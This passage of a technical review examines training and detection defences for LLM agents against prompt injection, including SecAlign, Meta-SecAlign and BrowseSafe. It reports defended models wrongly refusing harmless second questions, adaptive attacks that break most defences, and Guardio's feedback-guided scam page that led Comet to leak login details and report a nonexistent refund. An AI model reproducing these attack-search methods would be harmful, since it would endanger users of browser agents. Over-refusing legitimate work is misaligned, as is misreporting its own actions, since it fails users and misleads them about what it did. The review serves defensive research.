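StruQ, an earlier method, trains a model only on right answers, whereas SecAlign also shows it a wrong answer to avoid. StruQ's very low rates are misleading because the model became much worse at its ordinary work. On samples without an attack, the judge preferred the StruQ model's answers over the undefended model's only 18.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for SecAlign, where 50% would mean equal quality.

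SecAlign was trained with injections only at the end, and it worked less well against injections at the start, as expected if the model had partly learned where injections appear. But attacks succeeded least often in the middle, where the model had not seen injections in training either. Chen and colleagues describe SecAlign as most effective at the end, though their figures support this only in comparison with the start. Compared with the undefended model, SecAlign removed about nine in ten successful attacks in the middle and at the end, and eight in ten at the start, so resistance learned at one position carried over fairly well to the others.

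### Ignoring the user's request

The fixed position did more damage to the model's usefulness. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the SecAlign method to the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks for agents that use software tools. The model completed 59.8% of the tasks before the training and 6.2% afterwards.

In one of these tasks, the developer's message gives the agent several rules for using its tools. The user then asks it to read a file of notices from a landlord and adjust the rent payment. A model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty reply.

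This happened because every training example contained an injection, and the injection was always the last instruction in the input. A model could therefore fit the examples either by ignoring instructions in the data or by ignoring whichever instruction came last. Under the second rule, an agent that has not yet fetched any data ignores the user's request, because that request is the last instruction. The model had used position as a clue to where an instruction came from, much as the models that Ye and colleagues studied used writing style.

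### How Meta-SecAlign builds its training examples

Meta-SecAlign changes both the position of the injection and the source of the answers. It starts from a public collection of instructions for training chat models. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data is the word "omelette". The software picks another example at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and inserts it into the data.

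The injected question comes after the original data in 45% of the examples and before it in another 45%. The remaining 10% imitate a longer conversation, in which a fake answer to the user precedes the injected question. These injections have to come at the end, so 55% of all injections are at the end and 45% are at the start.

Each input needs a preferred answer and a rejected one. The original model writes the preferred answer, an omelette recipe, by responding to the user's instruction with the clean data. It writes the rejected answer by responding to the yoga question alone. The original model doesn't have to be secure to do this, because it is never given the two instructions together. SecAlign had instead used answers written by an older model, text-davinci-003.

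Training then minimizes a loss called direct preference optimization:

loss = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the original model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, which the team set to 0.1.

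Before training, the two models are identical, so both inner logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the yoga answer 22,000 times less probable and doesn't change the recipe's probability, the loss falls to about 0.31.

Position affects the loss only through the input x. When the injection always comes last, a model can reduce the loss by ignoring the last sentence. In the new examples, a model that did this would miss the word "omelette" almost half the time, and in those cases it could not write the right recipe.

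### What randomizing the position changed

Chen and colleagues trained several versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, which make it possible to separate the effect of position from the effect of the new answers. The table also includes WASP, a benchmark for web agents with 37 ordinary tasks. The agents in this experiment read each page as an accessibility tree.

| Injections in training | Source of the answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | WASP tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
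|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 59.8% | 62.2% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| End only | Older model | 6.2% | 45.9% | 0% | 12.4% |
| End only | Model itself | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Start or end | Older model | 15.5% | 48.6% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Start or end | Model itself | 84.5% | 59.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

Randomizing the position raised the number of completed AgentDojo tasks from 15 to 82 out of 97 with the model's own answers, but only from 6 to 15 with the older answers. Chen and colleagues credit the random position with a gain of 69 percentage points, but that gain also depended on using the model's own answers.

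Some of that gain probably didn't come from removing the shortcut. The final model completed 25 percentage points more tasks than the original, whereas the same training slightly reduced the scores of three other models. In the logs, the original Llama model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop, and the training somehow fixed both problems. Removing the shortcut would explain a recovery to about 60%, but not the rise beyond it.

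The test conditions may also exaggerate the harm from a fixed position. In AgentDojo, the team repeated the user's request after the tool results, a standard precaution against injections. This put a genuine instruction where the end-only training had always put an injection. The repetition can't explain the whole effect, however, because the model in the rent task stopped responding before it had called any tool. End-only training also reduced accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 50.0% to 38.9%. Accuracy was 48.0% after training with random positions.

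The effect on security was much smaller. Either change alone reduced attack success on SEP from 12.4% to about 4%, and the two together did no better. This version of the SEP test counted a sample as a successful attack if any of six injections worked, including some at the start of the data. The end-only model trained on its own answers therefore also resisted injections at the start, even though it had seen none there in training.

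On AgentDojo, attack success rose from 0% to 1.9% when the injection's position became random. The models trained with the injection only at the end may have avoided attacks partly because they did so little.

The web results show the same pattern, but they involve so few cases that the differences could easily be due to chance. On WASP, randomizing the position raised the number of completed tasks from 18 to 22 out of 37. Attacks diverted the agent at some point in one of 84 attempts, compared with five for the end-only version. All 84 attempts used the same two user tasks, and even the original model carried out the attacker's whole task only twice.

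Using only two positions is also a narrow form of randomization, because a model could still learn to distrust only the first and last sentences of the data. To check for this, Chen and colleagues inserted between two and ten injections in the middle of each of about 11,000 news articles. Attacks succeeded 52.9% of the time against the original model and never against the final one. This rules out the two-position shortcut, but it doesn't show that randomizing positions made the model resistant, since SecAlign had already done well against injections in the middle when trained only with injections at the end.

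Wang and colleagues blamed their disappointing results for random styles and zoom partly on the small capacity of their low-rank correction. Meta-SecAlign also trained only a low-rank correction, with a rank of 32 instead of 8, on 19,157 examples. A correction of this kind can evidently change how a model responds to the position of text. The two experiments differ in their losses and models as well as in rank, so comparing them doesn't show what Wang and colleagues should have changed.

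### Instructions that a web agent should follow

Meta-SecAlign relies on the developer to mark which parts of the input are trusted. A whole web page would count as untrusted, including the instructions the agent has to follow, such as a request for a postcode. But in every training example, the right response was to ignore the instruction in the data, wherever it appeared.

The final model can process commands in the data as text instead of ignoring them. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rewrite 804 imperative sentences more concisely, it correctly rewrote 78.9% of them. The original model correctly rewrote only 19.8%, and its failures were usually responses to the command. The final model's ability is useful when an agent has to summarize or translate a page, but entering a postcode requires the agent to act on the page's instruction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method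 offers no protection when the agent must work out which part of the input to follow.

The injections in training were also usually unrelated to the user's task. A question about yoga stands out in a request for an omelette recipe, while an instruction to confirm the delivery address fits into the task of buying coffee filters. The injections in the news articles were worded to suit each article, but they all asked the model to print the same irrelevant word. A model could resist these unrelated injections by noticing the change of subject, and randomizing their position would not remove that shortcut.

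### Harmless text that defended models reject

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts by giving defended models only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake. It tested StruQ and SecAlign, which both train with injections at the end. It did not test Meta-SecAlign.

To measure the effect of position, they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and scored the answers separately. The table gives the refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

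| Model | Security training | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models answered the first question almost as readily as before but often refused the second, so their accuracy on the second question fell. With SecAlign, Mistral's fell from 48.6% to 3.8%. In prompts with five questions, the StruQ version of Mistral became less likely to answer each successive one. The empty replies in AgentDojo were evidently not limited to one benchmark or one model.

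Meta-SecAlign would probably do better on this test, because in its training the text at the end is often text that the model needs. But that text is data, such as the name of a dish, whereas the second question in this test is another instruction.

Li and colleagues measured how often models refused 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks, such as "override". Llama 3 refused 7.1% of these prompts without security training, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. The larger increase was only ten prompts. For Mistral, StruQ raised the refusal rate from 2.7% to 15.0%, while SecAlign reduced it to zero.

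The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points from a single word, comes from LakeraGuard, a filter that checks text before it reaches the model. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts with attack-related words. But the two sets also differed in other ways. When Li and colleagues removed the attack-related words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7%, so the words accounted for only about 11 points. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, removing them reduced the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. Wording is therefore a shortcut for some defences, but its strength varies widely.

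The evidence for a third shortcut, distrust of unfamiliar topics, is weaker. Li and colleagues report that Llama 3's average accuracy on three academic benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Five of the six averages they report for the two models equal those from the two-question experiment, where many errors were refusals to answer the second question. On the first MMLU question alone, Llama 3 lost 8 percentage points with StruQ and 13 with SecAlign. Some general loss of ability remains, but it could have causes other than unfamiliar topics.

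Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks to the training data. A page generator needs harmless instructions anyway, and these could serve as such examples if they shared the injections' positions, wording and topics.

### Positions on real web pages

A web page has many more positions for an injection than the start and end of a text. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 14,719 realistic pages for testing detectors, which are models that decide whether a page contains an injection. The injections are placed in nine kinds of position. Five are in the page's code, including comments, hidden text and hidden form fields, and four are in visible paragraphs, lists, footers and tables.

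Both the attacked and the harmless pages contain distractors that resemble injections, so a detector cannot succeed by flagging everything that looks suspicious. Perplexity, which created the benchmark, fine-tuned a detector that scored 90.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.3%, and PromptGuard-2, a small filter that Zhang and colleagues consider poorly suited to long, complex pages, scored at most 36%. The Decoder reports that nearly 10% of attacks got past Perplexity's detector, and that the company is most worried about injections that blend into realistic page content.

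In BrowseSafe, the wording of an injection varies with its placement. The software inserts some injections into hidden elements by conventional means, but for visible placements a language model rewrites the passage to suit the page. If a detector finds more injections in code comments than in footers, the reason could be the location or the footers' more natural wording. To separate the effects of location and wording, a page generator would have to put the same text in both places.

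*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger successor with 38,675 attacked pages, of which 32,187 contain injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on the real web between September 2025 and September 2026. Language models rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the injections unchanged.

| Location of the injection | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
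| Paragraph in the page | 11,105 | 29% |
| User-generated content | 9,960 | 26% |
| Shared document | 8,432 | 22% |
| Email or message | 3,654 | 9% |
| Footer | 211 | 0.5% |
| End of a long document | 41 | 0.1% |

The last row is the closest match to the position SecAlign used in all its training examples. A developer who trained agents only on injections at the end of a text would prepare them for a rare case.

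These counts don't represent the web as a whole. The injection had to appear in the page's HTML code, in two text versions and in a screenshot. If it didn't, the software tried other locations and discarded the page if those failed too. This requirement favours visible text, which may be one reason the counts differ from Khodayari and colleagues' scan, where about 70% of injections were in parts of the page that browsers don't display. The browser agent also read emails and shared documents, which a public web archive would mostly not include.

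*BrowseSafe++* pairs each attacked page with a copy that lacks the injection. The two copies have the same topic, layout and harmless instructions, so a detector cannot use these to tell them apart. The training loss includes the term

λ softplus( m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻) )

where f is the detector's score, x⁺ is the attacked page and x⁻ is the clean copy. Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative numbers and grows steadily for positive ones. The term therefore penalizes the detector unless it scores the attacked page higher by at least about m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

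This pairing removes accidental differences between pages, but not every shortcut. The clean copy has nothing in place of the injection, so any trace of an inserted passage distinguishes the two copies. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to flag English text on a Polish page. Putting a harmless English instruction at the same place in the clean copy would remove both clues.

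The resulting text detector had F1 scores of 98.3% on HTML and about 93% on the two simplified text versions. It wrongly flagged 1.4–7.4% of clean pages, compared with 19–28% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no special training for the task. Those two models apparently struggle to tell a page's ordinary instructions from injections. The overall scores don't show how much of the detector's advantage came from the pairing.

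Detection of the same injections fell when the page was in Markdown, a plain-text version with simple formatting marks, and the size of the drop depended on the injection's wording. The drop was 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that tried to change the agent's role or preferences or to lure it with tools, but only 4 points for those that told the agent to ignore earlier instructions. Stock phrases of that kind are easier to recognize without the page's code, and randomizing the injection's position doesn't stop a detector from relying on them.

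A model that detects injections well may still follow them when it acts as an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page as an attack in the separate test. Better detection across many placements is therefore only indirect evidence that an agent would resist injections in those placements. Resistance to fixed injections at random positions also doesn't protect an agent from adaptive attackers, who can choose both the wording and the position.

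An injection in a screenshot has a two-dimensional position, and its size, contrast and nearby elements can also vary. Meta-SecAlign randomly places the injection at the start or end of a text, which doesn't vary any of these visual properties. A test closer to the screenshot setting would train an agent with injections and harmless instructions at some screen positions, then measure attack success and task completion at positions not used in training.

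## Attackers choose their pages: average-case training against worst-case attack

Training on randomized pages lowers an agent's average failure rate over the pages a generator can produce. An attacker needs only one page on which the agent fails, and can search for it after training has ended. The attacker will choose a wording precisely because the agent handles it badly. Robots don't face this problem, because how slippery a floor is doesn't depend on how badly the robot walks on slippery floors.

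### Two different objectives

Let c be everything the attacker can choose and e everything else, including the user's task. For an attacker who posts a review in a shop, c is the text of the review. For an attacker who owns the site, c is the whole page. Let L(π; c, e) be 1 if an agent with policy π does what the injection asks and 0 if it does not. Domain randomization looks for the policy that minimizes

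E_{c∼ρ} [ E_e [ L(π; c, e) ] ]

where ρ is the distribution from which the page generator draws injections. This is the average attack success rate on generated pages. A secure agent needs a policy that minimizes

max_{c∈A} E_e [ L(π; c, e) ]

where A is the set of everything the attacker could write. This is the success rate of the best possible attack.

Suppose A contains 1,000 injections, all equally likely in training. One agent obeys each of them 1% of the time. Another refuses 999 of them and always obeys the remaining one. The average attack success rate is 1% for the first agent and 0.1% for the second, so the second is better by the standard of domain randomization. But an attacker who finds the one injection that works on the second agent can make it obey every time.

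Nobody can compute the maximum, because A is too large. Researchers estimate it with an adaptive attacker who knows or probes the defended agent. The estimate can only be too low, since the attacker may miss attacks that work.

### Which premises fail

The theory of Chen, Hu and colleagues assumes that training can produce the real environment, but a page generator cannot produce everything an attacker might write. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, put a typical model's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, which are words and fragments of words. That allows 10¹²⁵ different 25-token passages. Most are gibberish, but gibberish can also divert a model. An attacker can search outside the support of ρ, where training could not correct the agent's mistakes. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that real attacks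 will inevitably differ from the ones developers trained on.

The distribution also shifts, because attackers change their methods when an agent learns to resist them. A floor's friction doesn't change when a robot learns to walk on it. A training set of known injections therefore consists of attacks on earlier models. Adversarial training is meant to keep up by generating new attacks during training.

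The assumption of recoverability also fails for the actions that matter most. In the theory, a policy tries actions and works out from the results which environment it is in. An agent that tests an instruction by obeying it may send a payment or leak a password before it learns whether the instruction was malicious. It can gather some information safely, for instance by checking the page's address. But an attacker who owns the page controls much of the other evidence, whereas a puck's movement depends on its true weight.

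Invariance is still the right goal, because the correct action is the same whether a generator or an attacker wrote the injection. But good results on random pages don't show that the agent has learned to ignore every injection.

### How far 10,000 clean pages go

Suppose an agent resists the injections on 10,000 independently generated pages. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true failure rate on such pages is at most about 0.03%, because

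(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

If the failure rate is 0.03%, a test of 10,000 variants has only a 5% chance of finding no failures. By the same calculation, an attacker who draws 10,000 variants from the same generator has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

| Variants the attacker tries | Chance of success at a 0.03% failure rate | Chance of success at a 0.003% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
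| 100 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

To keep an attacker who tries 10,000 variants below a 5% chance of success, the developer needs a failure rate of about 0.0005% or less. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence requires testing about 584,000 pages without a failure, 58 times as many as the attacker tries. The true rate may be lower, but the developer can't tell from this test.

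The attacker's search can be cheap. In one of Saban's experiments, 100 automated attack runs on browser agents cost about $10. At that price, testing 10,000 variants would cost around $1,000.

An attacker who learns something from each failure needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses at random. Suppose an injection has five properties, such as its tone and its stated reason, each with five options, and only one of the 3,125 combinations works. A random guess succeeds about 0.03% of the time. If the agent's response shows whether each property is right, the attacker can settle them one by one in at most 25 attempts.

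Nasr and colleagues make the same point about their own automated search. They write that the problem essentially becomes random search if the attacker learns only whether an attempt succeeded, so they gave their search the model's replies and a score for how close each attempt came to succeeding.

An attacker can also use a page found in one search against many victims. Users of the same browser agent rely on the same model, so the attacker can test a page on a private copy of the product and publish it only when it works.

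The attacker does not control the user's task, window size or zoom level, but this protects the agent only weakly. An attacker can test each candidate injection in many random layouts and keep the one that works most often. This search estimates E_e, the inner average in the worst-case formula, and maximizes it. Testing every candidate in 100 layouts takes up to 100 times as much computation, but the resulting injection is likely to work for more users.

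### Trained defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The table shows how defences against prompt injection performed on 80 cases from AgentDojo, the tool-use benchmark that Meta-SecAlign's developers also used. In the automated search, one language model rewrote the injection, the defended agent responded, and another model scored the result.

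| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can recognize it as data | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
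| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The result for Meta-SecAlign is the most relevant to domain randomization, because its training randomized the injection's position. AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded against it only 2% of the time, but it gave almost no protection against an attacker who could search for a better wording.

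Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, so these percentages don't forecast how often criminals would succeed. They deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. When they attacked the detectors, their search had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the injected task, whether or not it completed the user's. They broke all 12 defences either fully or substantially.

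They also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of the cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. But most individual attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any of the six defended models. The success rate of individual attempts is therefore a poor measure of what a group of determined attackers can achieve.

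Pandya and colleagues attacked SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, with full access to the models' weights. The injection told the model to print a particular word, and an algorithm added tokens around this instruction to make the model more likely to follow it. They compared a standard algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), with a new one that searched for tokens that would concentrate the model's attention on the injected instruction. Attention is the set of numerical weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it writes the next one.

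| Added tokens | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, new attack | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 after the instruction | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 20 after, 5 before | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 20 after, 10 before | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 20 after, 15 before | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Each figure comes from 40 examples, so one example accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Pandya and colleagues attribute the rising success rates to the larger number of tokens. But the first five extra tokens were also the first to come before the instruction, so their position may explain some of the sharp rise for Llama 3.

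The experiment also shows how much the quality of the feedback matters. GCG chooses which token substitutions to test by using gradients to estimate how each would affect the probability of the attacker's target word. In 50 examples, Pandya and colleagues found that choosing substitutions this way did no better on average than testing random ones and keeping the best. The new attack worked better because it began with a more informative measure of progress.

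Attackers can get the weights of open models but usually not those of commercial agents, so this experiment assumes an unusually well-informed attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not need the weights for their search.

### Learning from an agent's objections

The security company Guardio tried a guided search on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, in a test reported by The Hacker News in March 2026. According to Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, the user asked Comet to log in to a pet shop account and submit a refund form. Guardio built a deliberately crude imitation of the shop's login page, but Comet refused to use it and explained why.

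Guardio found that the traffic between the browser and Perplexity's servers contained more of the agent's reasoning than the user could see. Its software collected this reasoning, and another AI agent rewrote the page to deal with each objection. Comet's warnings became milder and more specific with the second and third versions. On the fourth, Comet entered the user's login details and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The process took less than four minutes.

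The page contained no instruction to abandon the user's task, so this was a scam rather than a prompt injection. The agent still made a mistake about provenance, because it misjudged who had made the page. Guardio described only one complete run and inferred that the finished page would work on everyone who uses the same agent. The inference is plausible because those users share a model, although the model may not respond the same way every time.

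Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining exactly why. In the example with five properties, hiding the reasons would raise the maximum number of attempts from 25 to 3,125. It would also leave honest users without an explanation when the agent wrongly refuses a genuine shop. The attacker would still see whether the agent went ahead, so a patient attacker could still search at random.

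### Recent results for browser agents

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of several models in 129 browser environments kept out of training. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, supplied the injections, with ten attempts in each environment. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting.

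| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The 0% figure for Opus 5 that The Decoder cited therefore applies to the model with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, including probes that check what the agent reads for injections and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic selected the 129 test environments, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, zero breaches would be consistent with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

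Without the safeguards, 3.7% of the 1,290 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 48, and all of them were in only 11 environments. In those 11, attacks worked more than 40% of the time. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 40 environments would have had at least one breach.

The same pattern appears in a computer-use test with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts in each. About 15 of the 2,800 attacks on Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. An attacker who knew which scenario that was would have succeeded about 7.5% of the time.

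Resistance also varies between settings, as Saban found with earlier models. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in a coding test, 0.82% in the computer-use test and 29.7% in the browser.

Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and could be detected if they make repeated attempts. The risk of detection matters somewhat when every test has to pass through the developer's servers, but not when attackers can run an open model on their own computers. Guardio's test also shows that outsiders can make at least four attempts against a commercial browser.

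The tests may have been too easy in other respects. In the coding test, the automated attacker used methods on Opus 5 that it had learned on earlier models. When Anthropic published the results, it was still preparing a programme for outside researchers to attack the new model directly. Some of the evidence therefore comes from attackers who, in the terms of Nasr and colleagues, moved before the defence was complete.

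The improvement is still large. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts had breached Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios, though the tests may not have been identical. Anthropic has not published a comparison showing how much of the improvement came from varying the training pages.

### What average-case training still achieves

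Many attackers don't adapt, and the web scans found mostly stock phrases. An agent that resists these on any page avoids most of the injections now on the public web. This could change quickly if agents start handling more money, because attackers would have more reason to pay for a search.

Training can also make the attacks that take the least effort fail. Saban tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a system prompt that told it to follow any instructions on the page. The model still resisted the hand-written injections, so the resistance must have come from training rather than from a warning in the prompt.

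Saban's $10 attack added random tokens to hand-written injections and kept any change that helped. Five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and injection all failed, against both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The only feedback was whether an attempt had succeeded, so the attack was close to random search, and with only 20 combinations tested across the two models, the true share of vulnerable combinations could be as high as 14%. Saban does not claim that a better-funded attacker would fail. In a separate test on current models, the agent attempted what the attacker wanted in 5 of 20 runs when the malicious text was part of the page's content, compared with 1 of 30 when it was in a pop-up.

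Removing a shortcut makes the attacker's search longer. If an agent distrusts only text at the end of a page, an attacker can defeat it by moving the injection, which takes one or two attempts. If position no longer matters, the attacker has to find a wording that works. The extra work may discourage someone who expects to gain little from each page, but a working page can be used against many people, so the extra effort per victim may be tiny.

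Complete protection may be unrealistic. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection in agentic browsers is "unlikely to ever" be fully resolved, according to The Hacker News.

### When random noise can give a guarantee

In image recognition, there is a mathematical connection between average and worst-case errors. Researchers study it by adding random noise to an image, with a standard deviation of σ for each colour value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that a model gets wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image, the distance to the nearest error is

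d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found that the nearest errors of real image models were at roughly this distance. A model that makes fewer mistakes under random noise should therefore also be harder to attack with small, deliberate changes.

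The connection is encouraging, but reducing the error rate on random noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. Take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and let σ be 0.1. The random noise moves the image a distance of about 39. If the model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away. The model handles almost every random change of length 39 but fails on a well-chosen change less than a hundredth as long. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only double the distance to the nearest error, to about 0.48.

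Randomized smoothing turns this connection into a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, have a model classify many noisy copies of an image and take the most common answer. Domain randomization adds variation only during training, whereas smoothing also adds it whenever the model is used. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B, no change to the image shorter than

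R = (σ / 2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

can alter the result of the vote. This works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Most copies of the altered image could just as well have been copies of the original, so only a limited share of the votes can change.

If the model gives the same answer for 10,000 noisy copies, then with 95% confidence p_A is at least 0.9997 and p_B is at most 0.0003, so R is about 3.4σ. This rules out every successful change smaller than R, including changes nobody has tried, whereas 10,000 trials without a failure on web pages could still leave an attacker with a 95% chance of success.

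The guarantee holds only if the attacker's change stays within a limit, and an injection easily exceeds any useful limit. Suppose a short sentence in a screenshot turns 2,000 pixels from white to black. With three colour values per pixel, this is a change of length √6,000, or about 77. For R to be that large after 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 23. The whole range from black to white is 1, so the agent could not read anything through that much noise.

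Page text has no natural equivalent of a small change. Pandya and colleagues point out that measures of distance made sense for images because they captured visible distortion, but that a language model can receive tens of thousands of tokens and an attacker's text can be long without attracting attention. Changing one word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Limiting the number of passages an attacker controls, rather than their wording, does not guarantee a working defense. Software could show the agent many copies of a page, keep each passage in a copy independently with probability q, and choose the action that the agent selects most often. An injection in one passage would then affect at most a share q of the copies, whatever its wording, but the price of the coffee filters would also appear in only a share q. Suppose the agent needs the price to choose the right action and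 obeys the injection whenever it sees it. The agent then follows the injection in a share q of the copies. It selects the right action in at most q(1 − q), the share that show the price but not the injection, so the software does not choose the right action.

The method could work if the software kept the shop's own text in every copy and deleted only text by strangers. To do that, it would already have to know who wrote each passage.

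## Training on variations chosen by an adversary or a curriculum

An agent learns less and less from random pages as it improves. If it obeys an injection on one generated page in 1,000, the other 999 give no information about its remaining weakness. Adversarial training concentrates on cases that the current model fails on. A curriculum matches cases to the model's current ability, and usually makes them harder as it improves. Roboticists tried both soon after they began randomizing simulators, and several groups have now applied them to injections.

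### From random settings to chosen ones

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, kept the random draws but trained only on the worst results. Their method draws many sets of simulator settings, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the lowest-scoring runs, typically the worst 10%. It maximizes

E_{μ∼ρ} [ J_μ(π) | J_μ(π) ≤ q_ε ]

where J_μ(π) is the policy's score with settings μ, and q_ε is the score that separates the worst share ε of the runs from the rest. With ε = 1, this is ordinary domain randomization. As ε shrinks, it approaches the worst-case objective that a secure agent needs.

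In the earlier example with 1,000 injections, the agent that always obeyed a single injection had a lower average failure rate than the one that obeyed each injection 1% of the time. Over the worst 100 injections, both fail 1% of the time. Over the worst ten, the first agent fails 10% of the time and the second still fails 1%, so a small ε exposes the first agent's weakness. But the method still has to draw the bad injection by chance, and it can never draw one outside the support of ρ.

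Rajeswaran and colleagues tested EPOpt on simulated walking and hopping robots. Policies trained with one body mass failed when the mass changed, while policies trained with EPOpt worked across a wide range of masses. The EPOpt policies also worked with different body masses when training had varied only other properties, such as friction.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replaced the random draws with a second policy. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, this adversary pushed the robot at chosen points, such as a hopper's foot, and earned whatever reward the robot lost. The two policies trained in turns. The robots coped better with changes in mass and friction, although the adversary had only applied forces. Engineers still decided where the adversary could push and how hard.

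*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* found, however, that a newly trained adversary could often easily defeat a policy trained against only one adversary, and that training against several worked better.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) developed active domain randomization to find informative settings without rewarding failure directly. The method runs the policy in a standard simulator and in altered ones, and trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart. It then samples more of the settings whose runs are easy to identify as altered, because those settings change the robot's behaviour most. In a simulated moon landing, the method concentrated on weak engines, and the policy learned to land with them more reliably. On simulated tasks and a real robot arm, it produced more consistent policies than uniform sampling did.

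OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), is a curriculum. The simulator starts with a single value for each setting. The software regularly tests the policy at the edge of a range, for instance with the largest cube allowed so far. The range widens if the policy does well there and narrows if it does badly. Training therefore doesn't start with a range too wide for the policy to learn, a problem that Hamed and colleagues suspected in their experiments.

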